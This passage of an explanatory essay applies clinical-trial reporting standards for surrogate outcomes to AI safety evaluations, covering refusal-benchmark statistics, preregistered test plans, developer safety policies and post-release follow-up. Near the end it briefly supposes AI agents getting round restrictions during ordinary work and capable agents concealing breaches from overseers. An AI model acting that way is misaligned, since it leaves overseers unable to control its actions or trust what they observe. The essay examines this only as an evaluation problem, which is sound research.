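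Manyara and colleagues further advise investigators to calculate the sample size for the target outcome as well as for the surrogate, and to justify using the surrogate if it saves few or no participants. Investigators who had no validation evidence on which to base the sample size should say so. Both pieces of advice suit AI developers, almost all of whom would have to report that they had no such evidence.

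### A dated plan for an AI test

A developer without a validated threshold can still decide in advance what it will do with each possible result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires the system card, at a minimum, to state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the card must also state whether the developer registered this interpretation of the results beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, this rule could give full credit even to a developer that admits it registered nothing.

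A plan for a human uplift trial might read:

> We are filing this plan on 1 March, before testing any version of the new model. We will compare novices' success in the laboratory with and without the model. If the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates lies wholly below 2, we will treat a doubling as ruled out and release the model with standard safeguards. If it lies wholly above 2, we will block the model from giving the public laboratory help. If it includes 2, the result is inconclusive, and we will block that help until a larger trial settles the question. We chose 2 by judgement and know of no study that links this threshold to the number of attacks.

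Under this plan, the 2025 novice trial, whose interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, would have been inconclusive and the block would have stayed. A developer without a plan could describe the same result as "no significant difference" and remove the block.

The plan also has to cover details that are easy to change later. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked the exact prompts, the pass and fail criteria and the scoring scripts before collecting any data. Their software also checked the model's identifier after every call and stopped if the provider had switched versions.

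Timing is harder for developers because they test many versions of a model during training, and a plan filed after the first test is written with some results already known. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) demonstrates a way around this. The researchers piloted their method on 14 existing models, registered the full protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released after that date, so they could not have adjusted their thresholds to suit those models. A developer could do the same by piloting on its current model and registering the plan for the next one.

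### Anthropic's thresholds before and after February 2026

Developers' safety policies already contain parts of such a plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists the elements they share, including capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy built around Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from all its deployed models.

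The new approach still has thresholds, but they matter less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes one called CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. According to the card, whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less load-bearing" for the overall assessment where safeguards already keep the risk low.

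One exercise in that card illustrates the case for fixed thresholds. Six teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic called the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability, but judged the model to be below the threshold because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. The company admitted that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The judgement may well be right, but outsiders can check it only if they know which results would have reversed it. In the card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2, "with some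 uncertainty".

A written threshold also limits reinterpretation only until the developer changes it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and criticises the rewrite for breaking promises people had relied on. Revisions can also make a threshold stricter. Anthropic believes its current threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which differs from the older AI R&D-4 threshold, would cover several of its past models.

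The first argument for judgement is that the tests are weak. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says that Anthropic attributed the change to growing uncertainty about when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A rule based on a saturated quiz cannot separate a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and an exercise with six teams is too small to justify an automatic pause. A developer can also take precautions without settling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 can significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons, but it applies the safeguards as if the model could.

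This is a good argument against letting one score decide everything, but a weaker one against advance commitments, because a developer can also commit in advance to how it will use its judgement. The developer can list the evidence it will weigh, name the results that would count against release, and decide what to do when a test saturates. For example, the plan could require an uplift trial once the model passes a quiz, because the quiz can then no longer rule out the danger.

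### What 520 refusals can show

The plan also needs to fix the size of the test. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model refuses them all. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the solution to:

(1 − failure rate)⁵²⁰ = 0.05

The failure rate could be as high as about 0.57%, or one failure in 174 requests. At that rate, 10 million similar requests would produce about 57,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

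In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many prompts a developer would need to support stronger claims. The last column of the table compares a model that fails at the stated rate with one that fails half as often. It shows how many prompts the tested model would have to refuse, without a single failure, to multiply the odds that it is the safer of the two by ten.

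| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts reveal no failure | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The first row shows that 520 refusals are strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, and Kaur objects to critics who call such tests worthless. The same result is only weak evidence about rarer failures. A reader who thought rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely before the test would still give the higher rate a 44% chance after 520 refusals.

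A developer can use the table to work out the test size from the harm it is willing to tolerate, much as item 7a.1 starts from an effect that matters. If it would accept no more than 100 failures in 10 million requests, it needs nearly 300,000 prompts with no failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often as an old one with a 1% failure rate, it needs about 3,700 prompts for each model, whereas using AdvBench would give it a 23% chance.

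Kaur concludes that public benchmarks fall short by three orders of magnitude, or a factor of about a thousand, for rare harms. Whether this is right depends on the rate of harm and the benchmark. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, detecting a tenfold shift takes 886 times as many prompts as AdvBench has, but only 219 times as many as the largest of the paper's eight test sets, which has 2,100. At 1 in 10,000, AdvBench falls short by a factor of 89. "Two to three orders of magnitude" would be a fairer summary for these rates, and nobody knows the true rate for the most serious harms. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons category is that rare.

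### Testing the assumptions

These figures treat every prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from the same template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the later versions add less information. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by:

1 + (prompts per template − 1) × correlation within a template

With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%, or about 109,000 failures in 10 million requests. Kaur cautions that this shortcut is only approximate, but the error clearly makes the problem worse.

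The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to public chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is limited evidence against the assumption, because the real queries came from ordinary users and the benchmarks imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Without one, the 57,000 figure applies only to requests like those in AdvBench.

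Kaur's stronger claim is that no feasible benchmark can provide useful reassurance about failures rarer than about 1 in 70,000. This assumes a limit of 100,000 prompts, which may soon be too low, since OpenAI's simulation on its own coding tasks was already more than half that size. A million prompts would lower the boundary to about 1 in 700,000 only if they were independent, and a million different attacks are much harder to write than a million variations.

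Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it can't break a new model, the odds shift towards safety by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts would shift them at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team instead breaks 85% of safe models, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate the team's success rate on unsafe models, a developer would have to try the team on a model it knows to be dangerous. Estimating the rate on safe models requires models known to be safe, which are harder to find.

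The plan must also define what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run one attack, not a hundred. Kaur finds a related ambiguity in Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2, which reported a problem with four of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, so readers cannot calculate how often a single reply was harmful.

A stricter grader can also make failures detectable with a smaller test, because counting borderline replies raises the failure rate. But more of the replies it counts would never have hurt anyone, so the score is a less direct proxy for harm.

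### Who would hold the plan

A plan is only useful to outsiders if they can confirm its date. Trial investigators name a registry in their protocol and record the trial there. AI researchers can use general services such as AsPredicted, a website that stores dated research plans. The researchers who tested six future models used it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that an evaluation's creators publish a verifiable, dated plan before building the evaluation, including their criteria for choosing and excluding tasks.

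A national registry could be a more permanent place to file test plans. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments require developers to report their most advanced models, along with some safety information, before public deployment. The proposed registry would not record test plans, but a government could add a field for them. The government would also have to set an earlier deadline, because developers already have their results by deployment.

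A developer could also give its plan to an outside evaluator or a government AI safety institute. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that developers should share information with these bodies before training, partly so that they can prepare their own tests. The developer could hand over its plan at the same time. Sharing the plan privately would suit biological tests, where a public plan could reveal dangerous details or let the prompts leak into training data.

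A developer that trusts nobody with its plan could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is unchanged. However, a developer could publish hashes of several plans and later reveal only the one that fits its results. An outside party that held and had read all the plans would notice this selection.

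*Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for compulsory registration in AI research, cites a survey in which researchers reported that registration led to more stress and longer projects but still recommended it. Registration also doesn't stop researchers from changing their plans, and many trial reports depart from their protocols. But a public list of plans would let readers see such changes, as well as any tests that a developer registered and never reported.

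## Interpreting the score and following it up after release

After getting the results, a developer has to decide what to write about them. CONSORT-Surrogate has six items for this stage, covering the parts of a combined result (17a.1), the meaning and follow-up of the result (22.1 to 22.3), what participants knew (26.1) and who can reuse the data (26.2).

### Reporting every part of a combined score

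A composite outcome counts a participant as having an event if any of several things happens. In progression-free survival, for example, the events are the growth or return of a cancer, which is a surrogate, and death, which is a target outcome. In an audit of 106 trials with composite outcomes, 30 had a surrogate among the components. Under Item 17a.1, reports of such trials should give the effect on every component.

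Manyara and colleagues illustrate the item with a trial that compared robotic and open surgery to remove the bladder in people with cancer.

| Event | Robotic surgery (150 patients) | Open surgery (152 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from bladder cancer | 28 | 32 |
| Death from another cause | 10 | 11 |
| Recurrence, patient alive at last contact | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 49 | 50 |

The totals are almost the same, but the robotic group had five fewer deaths and four more living patients with a recurrence. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The breakdown is still useful because it shows that 81 of the 99 events were deaths, which a reader could not learn from the totals. Manyara and colleagues want the breakdown in the main text, not in an appendix.

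An average safety score is also a composite, and it can hide more than this. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 harmful prompts:

| Type of request | Prompts | Refused by old version | Refused by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 320 (80%) | 368 (92%) |
| Harassment | 200 | 170 (85%) | 188 (94%) |
| Malware | 200 | 180 (90%) | 188 (94%) |
| Self-harm | 200 | 192 (96%) | 176 (88%) |
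| All | 1,000 | 862 (86.2%) | 920 (92.0%) |

The average rises by almost six points and the number of failures falls by 42%, from 138 to 80. But failures on self-harm prompts triple, from 8 to 24, while failures on the other three types fall by 74 in total. If real requests came in the same proportions as the test prompts, the new version would do more harm overall if a self-harm failure were more than 4.6 times as harmful as an average failure of the other types. The developer may have good reasons to think a self-harm failure is not that harmful, but readers need all four rows to dispute those reasons.

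### Claiming no more than the score supports

Under item 22.1, authors should explain what the result means for the target outcome, given how well the surrogate predicts it. One of the examples is TOSYMA, a trial of a newer X-ray method for breast cancer screening. Its surrogate was the detection rate for invasive cancers. The investigators wrote that finding more cancers early might reduce deaths, but that this benefit would be in doubt if just as many cancers still appeared between screening rounds. In that case, they noted, the extra detections might be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused trouble. This is a good model because readers learn which later finding would undermine the hopeful interpretation.

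If earlier trials have produced a reliable formula for predicting the target outcome, Manyara and colleagues want authors to publish the prediction, its uncertainty and the formula. No AI developer can do this for harm yet, so its claims have to be weaker. For the invented test, an overclaim would be:

> The new version is 42% less likely to help people do harm.

The data support something like this:

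> The new version refused 920 of 1,000 harmful test prompts, compared with 862 for the old version, but it failed three times as often on prompts about self-harm. We know of no study that links changes in this score to changes in harm, so we cannot say whether fewer people will be hurt.

Item 22.2 covers whether the trial was large and long enough to detect the treatment's harms. The renal denervation investigators reported few adverse events but said they would need more patients and longer follow-up to judge safety. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, point out that surrogates predict a drug's benefits but not its risks.

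The item has to be adapted for AI because a refusal rate already concerns harm. The closest equivalent is to report harm that the score leaves out, including harm caused by the safety training. A model trained to refuse more often may refuse to answer a nurse who asks about overdoses, or end a conversation with someone in distress. Neither would lower the refusal rate. The developer could write that the test used only single requests, none of them legitimate, so it could not detect harm from long conversations or unnecessary refusals.

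### How accelerated approval works

Item 22.3 covers plans to check the finding on the target outcome. In one example, a trial of a drug combination for multiple myeloma had followed patients for nearly 17 months, too short a time to judge survival. The investigators promised to reassess survival in a later planned analysis. Another trial tested vosoritide, which increases height in children with achondroplasia, a genetic cause of short stature. Its investigators described an ongoing study that would follow the children to their adult height and record their quality of life and any operations. Authors may also state that they have no such plans, if they justify this.

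Researchers often do not follow up a surrogate result. Manyara and colleagues cite a survey of cardiovascular trials that used a surrogate as the primary outcome and appeared in three leading journals between 1990 and 2011. Only 27% of these trials had a later trial that checked the finding on a target outcome.

US drug law has a stronger version of item 22.3. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, after the AIDS crisis had shown the harm of making dying patients wait for long trials. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* allows the agency to approve a drug for such a disease if the drug affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". This is a lower standard than validation, and a biological argument may be enough to meet it.

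In return, the company normally has to run a confirmatory study to check whether the drug delivers the predicted benefit. The FDA must set the study's conditions by the date of approval, and these can include the protocol, enrolment targets and a completion date. If the study verifies the benefit, the drug moves to regular approval. If it does not, or if the company fails to pursue the study diligently, the FDA can withdraw approval. Until the benefit is verified, the drug's label must describe any uncertainty about it, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024).

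Congress strengthened these rules in late 2022, after a federal inspector found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule. The FDA can now require a study to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies have to report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also gave the agency a new expedited procedure for withdrawing drugs, with a right of appeal.

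The new procedure may be faster, but there is little evidence so far. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three cases in which a company contested a withdrawal. The two before the reform took 11 and 30 months, and the one since then took seven.

### How often confirmation comes

Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* reviewed approvals from 1992 to 2025, excluding vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies. The FDA had verified a benefit for 60% of the approved uses, 26% were still in confirmatory trials, and companies or the agency had withdrawn 14%. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* reported similar results, with 189 of 344 approvals converted to traditional approval and 45 withdrawn by 2024.

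Confirmation usually takes years. Among verified uses, the median time to full approval fell from 45.9 months in 1992–2014 to 33.6 months in 2015–2025. Part of this drop may not be real, because the later figure leaves out recent drugs whose trials are still running, which will include the slowest. For drugs approved since 2021, the expected median time to complete the trials is 47.4 months. *The scale of prolonged uncertainty* (2026) found 24 confirmatory requirements overdue in January 2026, seven of them by more than a year.

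Confirmatory trials that start early seem to finish sooner. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data showing that cancer drugs received full approval nearly two years earlier when the confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval. Companies with more promising drugs may start their trials earlier, so the head start may not explain the whole difference. It plausibly explains some of it, because patients have less reason to join a trial, where they might get the comparison treatment, once their doctor can prescribe the drug.

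The 60% also overstates how often anyone has confirmed a target outcome, because a confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) covers 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 2013 and 2017. The FDA converted 63% to regular approval, but only 43% showed improved survival or quality of life. According to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*, 44% of the conversions relied on progression-free survival, and one followed a negative trial.

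*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) counts patients instead of approvals. It estimates that 178,708 people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs during the early-access period. About 80% took a drug for a use that the FDA later converted to regular approval, but only 45% took one for a use with a proven survival benefit. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the years of life gained. Some of the other drugs may still have helped, for instance by relieving symptoms. A trial can also underestimate a survival benefit if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse.

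Eteplirsen, a drug for the fatal muscle disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows what can happen when a regulator does not enforce its conditions. Patients with the disease lack a protein called dystrophin, and the surrogate endpoint was the amount of dystrophin in their muscles. Key FDA staff thought this amount had to reach at least 10% of normal to predict a benefit. It stayed below 1% in the trials, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

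Accelerated approval is therefore a useful model for AI developers. As in the US system, the follow-up plan should have a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The one correction is that the plan should also name an outcome people care about directly, so that the developer cannot confirm one proxy with another.

### Confirmatory studies for AI models

The drug timetable would be far too slow for AI, because a three-year confirmatory study would probably finish after the developer had replaced the model. It makes more sense to follow up the score than the individual model, by repeating a short study with each major version. Each repetition would add a data point on whether changes in the score predict changes in the outcome.

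A human uplift trial can serve as a confirmatory study for a knowledge test. The developer can start it before release, as the FDA now prefers for drugs, and can run it without exposing the public to the model. But the trial does not test the link to actual attacks.

Incident rates measure harm more directly. The developer could count confirmed cases of fraud per million conversations before and after releasing a new version. But the users, the publicity and investigators' effort may all change over the same months, and any of these could affect the rate.

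A randomised comparison solves much of this problem. At release, the developer could keep a random share of accounts on the old version for a few months. Both groups would use the product over the same period, and the same investigators could examine cases from both without knowing which version each user had. Users kept on the old version would face no new risk from the product, although they would miss any improvement. Some of them may switch to another company's chatbot, which would make the two versions harder to compare, much as happens when patients switch treatments in cancer trials.

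People cannot investigate every conversation, so a developer would probably rely on an automated classifier to count cases. Dean and colleagues use a method called prediction-powered inference, which corrects an AI model's predictions with a small number of observed outcomes. For a simple rate, the correction is:

corrected rate = classifier's rate in all cases + (true rate − classifier's rate) in a checked random sample

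Suppose the classifier flags abuse in 2.0% of all conversations. In a random sample that human reviewers also check, the classifier flags 2.1% and the reviewers find abuse in 3.0%. The corrected rate is 2.0 + (3.0 − 2.1) = 2.9%. The developer should check samples from both versions, since the classifier may miss more cases in one than in the other.

With these pieces, an entry under item 22.3 might read:

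> We will check this refusal rate against confirmed fraud. From release on 1 June, a random 10% of accounts will keep the old version for 90 days. Outside investigators will review a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which version produced each one. We will publish the result by 31 October, whatever it is. If confirmed fraud is more common with the new version, we will restore the old one until we fix the problem.

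### Why a score that decides releases needs audits

Follow-up matters even more when developers trust a score enough to release changes without an experiment. Schultzberg shows that they then stop collecting the evidence that justified their trust. Before a company starts releasing changes based on their scores, it has both the score and the real outcome for each past change. Afterwards, it measures the outcome only for changes in the uncertain middle range, which still go to an A/B test. Changes with high scores go straight to users, so the company doesn't learn whether they helped.

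The score could then stop predicting the outcome for those changes without anyone noticing. In the customer-support example, large gains on the score might no longer lead to more resolved tickets, perhaps because the team has learned to write replies that the AI judge rates highly. The A/B tests on the middle range could still look the same as before.

Schultzberg's remedy is to still run A/B tests on a random fraction of the changes that the rule would ship. Because the selection is random, the tested changes are representative of the rest. If needed, the team can also test some of the changes it would have dropped.

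The figures in the customer-support example allow a rough estimate of how many audits a team would need. The changes that pass the shipping threshold should raise the resolution rate by an average of about 0.38 percentage points. Their measured effects would also vary by about 0.38 points (one standard deviation), mostly because each A/B test is imprecise. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the average gain has fallen to zero, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs:

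audits = (2.8 × 0.38 ÷ 0.38)² ≈ 8

A team that considers 200 changes a year would ship about 28 of them on the score alone. It would have to audit more than a quarter of those 28 to be reasonably sure of catching a complete failure within a year, and more to catch a partial one. The extra work is modest compared with testing all 28, but auditing only one or two would reveal very little.

The same problem affects safety scores. If a developer releases every model that passes a refusal test and never compares harm between versions, a long record of passes is no evidence that the test works. A developer can fairly easily justify auditing a safety change that passes, since the comparison group keeps a version the developer already considered safe enough. Testing failed versions on ordinary users is harder to justify, so the developer could study them with informed volunteers in a controlled setting.

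### When nobody can wait for the harm

A follow-up study works only if harm happens often enough to count and society can tolerate it while the study runs. Neither is true of an engineered pandemic. For a similar case in drug regulation, the FDA's draft guidance states that companies should not use accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible. Applied strictly to AI, this rule would mean that a good score on a biology test could never justify even a provisional release. The developer would need another basis for the decision, such as safeguards that limit the damage even if the score is wrong.

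The same law has a less strict option. The FDA may rely on a clinical endpoint that doctors can measure before death or irreversible damage, if it is reasonably likely to predict them. The counterpart for AI would be an intermediate outcome, a real event on the path to catastrophe that is survivable and happens often enough to count. The table includes some possible candidates.

| Catastrophic harm | Intermediate outcome | What remains unknown |
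|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Novices complete more laboratory steps with the model's help | Whether someone with harmful intent would get the same help and finish the remaining steps |
| Biological attack | Investigators confirm that a user seeking a weapon received usable advice | How many such users escape detection, and whether the advice made a difference |
| Cyberattack that disables a power grid | Attackers use the model to break into smaller organisations | Whether help with small targets carries over to well-defended ones |
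| Loss of control over AI agents | Agents get round restrictions during ordinary work | Whether minor breaches and major ones have the same causes |

Each of these is closer to the harm than a quiz score or a refusal rate. The second is probably the most informative for biological attacks because it involves real users with real intent, but it is also the hardest to count because careful attackers will hide their intent. A count of zero could mean that the safeguards work or that the investigators are missing cases.

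Minor incidents may be a poor guide to disasters. A developer that fixes every minor breach its agents commit might remove the careless breaches and leave those in which a capable agent conceals what it is doing. The count would then fall while the risk stayed the same or grew, so a falling count is not proof of safety. A rising count is more useful because it gives the developer a reason to act before anything irreversible happens.

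Eteplirsen is a warning here too, because the agency approved the drug even though it fell far short of the threshold its staff had in mind. A developer should decide in advance what level of an intermediate outcome would make it restrict or withdraw the model. In an honest entry under item 22.3, the developer would state that it has no plan to verify the score against attacks, because waiting for them would be unacceptable. It would also name the intermediate outcome and the level that triggers action, and admit that the link between that outcome and attacks rests on expert judgement.

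### Telling participants

Item 26.1 covers whether trial participants were told, before they enrolled, that the trial would judge the treatment by a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues found no published trial report that reported this well, and they had also found no protocol to quote, so they wrote their example by adding a phrase about the surrogate to a standard statement on informed consent.

The gap is part of a wider weakness in consent forms. In a survey of 172 consent documents from early-phase trials, only 45% of those that mentioned a health benefit specified it. A patient who reads that a drug "works" may reasonably assume that it prolongs life, when the trial will measure only tumour size.

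For AI, the closest equivalents are volunteers in uplift trials and users whose accounts are part of a randomised comparison. Volunteers should know that success in the laboratory stands in for a more serious outcome, and users should know that the company is comparing two versions and what it will measure.

Ordinary users resemble patients who take a drug after accelerated approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that a safety board watches over the participants in a confirmatory trial and can stop it, but patients who get the same drug from their own doctor lack that protection. Those patients at least have a label that describes the uncertainty. A chatbot could show a similar notice where users will see it:

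> We tested how often this model refuses dangerous requests. We do not yet know whether a better score means fewer people are harmed. We expect to publish the first results in October.

The notice would not reach everyone at risk, since a fraud victim may never have used the model. The public system card has to give those people the same information.

### Sharing the data

Item 26.2 applies to trials that recorded both the surrogate and the target outcome. Other researchers need their data to validate the surrogate, so authors should state how to get access. For example, one lupus trial measured antibodies as the surrogate and disease flare-ups as the target outcome. Its investigators offered the data, without names, to researchers whose proposals they approved. The drug company Janssen also shares trial data, and has an independent panel at Yale University decide who may use it.

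Trial authors often don't share data they promised to share. Manyara and colleagues cite surveys in which researchers could obtain patient-level data from fewer than a quarter of trials, although most trial authors had said they would share it. Manyara and colleagues want authors who cannot share their data to explain why.

AI developers have good reason to be cautious about sharing chat logs, which contain private conversations, and biological test results, which may help an attacker. But validation across many changes requires neither. An outside researcher needs only one spreadsheet row for each past change, with a description of the change, its estimated effects on the score and the outcome, and the margin of error for each effect. If developers object that this list would reveal commercial plans or embarrassing failures, an independent panel could hold the data and run approved analyses.

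A reliable estimate requires hundreds of changes, which would be easier to gather if several developers contributed to the same collection. Researchers would have to analyse each company and type of change separately, because pooling them can create misleading associations.

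## Checking published system cards against the list

Anyone can check a published system card for these disclosures by picking a score that the developer presents as evidence that the system is safe or unsafe, then looking for the target outcome, the evidence supporting the proxy and the plan for follow-up. A reporting standard written for AI already covers some of these disclosures.

### A standard with 28 criteria

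*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, is a standard for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It cites CONSORT as a precedent. A team from organisations including GovAI, METR and SecureBio wrote it. Three members each expanded an earlier checklist, the team merged their drafts, and 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on the result.

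The criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to do its best, how the model performed, how people performed, and what the developer concludes. Each criterion has a minimum version and a stricter version that earns full credit. A fact must appear in the card itself to count, even if the benchmark's paper already includes it. Developers may leave out dangerous details if they share them with an independent body and print that body's statement in the card.

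As with CONSORT, a developer can comply fully with the standard and still report a poor test. The paper warns readers not to use the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

| CONSORT-Surrogate item | Closest STREAM criterion | What STREAM leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1b.1 and 2.1: the surrogate and its target outcome | 1(i): the capability tested, the type of attacker and the type of misuse | The proxy label, and its place in the summary |
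| 6a.1: why the trial uses a surrogate | 1(i): why the test suits the capability | Why the developer did not measure the harm |
| 6a.2: evidence of validity | 1(i): major gaps between tested and real-world capabilities | Evidence that the score predicts harm, or an admission that there is none |
| 7a.1: an effect large enough to matter | 1(ii): scores that would show a capability is present or absent | A link between those scores and harm |
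| 17a.1: every component of a combined outcome | None | Results for each part of an average |
| 22.1: what the result means | 6(i): conclusions about risk, tied to the evidence | How well the score predicts harm |
| 22.2: harms the design could miss | 1(i), in part | Harms outside the threat in question |
| 22.3: follow-up on the target outcome | 6(iii): predictions about future performance | Any check on the harm itself |
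| 26.1 and 26.2: informing participants and sharing data | None | Both |

None of the 28 questions in STREAM's summary checklist requires evidence that higher scores are associated with more harm. The closest is criterion 1(i), where full credit requires the developer to briefly justify the test as a measure of the capability and mention any major limitation. In STREAM's sample answer, a hypothetical troubleshooting test is "a good proxy" for PhD-level laboratory advice because expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step. This justification counts as "judged plausible" on the five-grade scale and is enough for full credit.

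The omission fits the authors' wish not to give safety teams much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves. A validation study would be a great deal more work. But item 6a.2 does not require a study either, since trial authors may answer that there is no evidence. A 29th criterion could follow the same pattern as the other 28:

> A system card meets the minimum if it states whether any study has compared changes in this score with changes in the harm, or in an outcome closer to that harm. It earns full credit if it gives the study's result, date and setting.

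Most developers could meet the minimum with one sentence.

STREAM also has many criteria with no counterpart in CONSORT-Surrogate, such as the model version, the safeguards active during the test and the agreement between graders. In medicine, the main CONSORT checklist covers the equivalent details of a trial. A reader auditing a system card needs to check both that the proxy is valid and that the test was done carefully, because the result is uninformative if either condition fails.

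### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers judged each criterion separately and recorded their reasons. All three then settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. The researchers had all helped write STREAM, so other graders might read its vaguer criteria differently.

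For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full, and for eight of those, at least one report met it in full. No report met any of the remaining seven. For instance, none printed a sample question, described in full how the testers had prompted the model, or specified what results would have overturned its conclusions.

These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and each report scored lower on its own. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report probably scored lower.

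One of their case studies shows how a missing detail can change the result. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up in laboratory experiments. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must select every correct answer.

| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, as in OpenAI's report | 59% | 59% |
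| All correct answers, as SecureBio recommends | 35% | 44% |

o3 looked no better than its predecessor in the easier format, which may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models. In the harder format, o3 scored nine percentage points higher than its predecessor. SecureBio had not yet published its advice, so OpenAI could not have followed it, and OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to another test. OpenAI's report named the format, but readers could not have known how much it mattered.

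STREAM's criterion 2(ii), which covers changes to a test's usual method, would alert readers to this problem. It would not help them decide whether nine points make an attack more likely, which is the question item 6a.2 covers.

In another case study, the Gemini report compared the new model only with older Gemini models, not with people. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The experts had taken the virology test in a harder format, so that comparison favors the model. But readers could not have told from the original chart that the model was near expert level.

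In September 2026, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had updated the software that runs the virology test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old version. With the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic published both sets of scores and does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems right. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, and its lead of 0.03 over Opus 5 is likewise too small to support much of a conclusion.

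Few scores come with a second measurement of this kind. The June 2026 study *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of results lack a basic field needed to reproduce them, and that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. Filling in the missing fields would make the scores easier to check, but it would not show whether they predict harm, since a second team could perfectly reproduce the results of an invalid proxy.

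### Six questions for each entry

An audit works best if it starts from a claim and traces it back to the measure behind it. The reader can then ask six questions about that entry:

1. Does the developer name the target outcome?
2. Does it call the measure a proxy, or admit as much in other words?
3. Does it give a reason for using the measure?
4. Does it cite evidence that the measure predicts the outcome, or admit that there is none?
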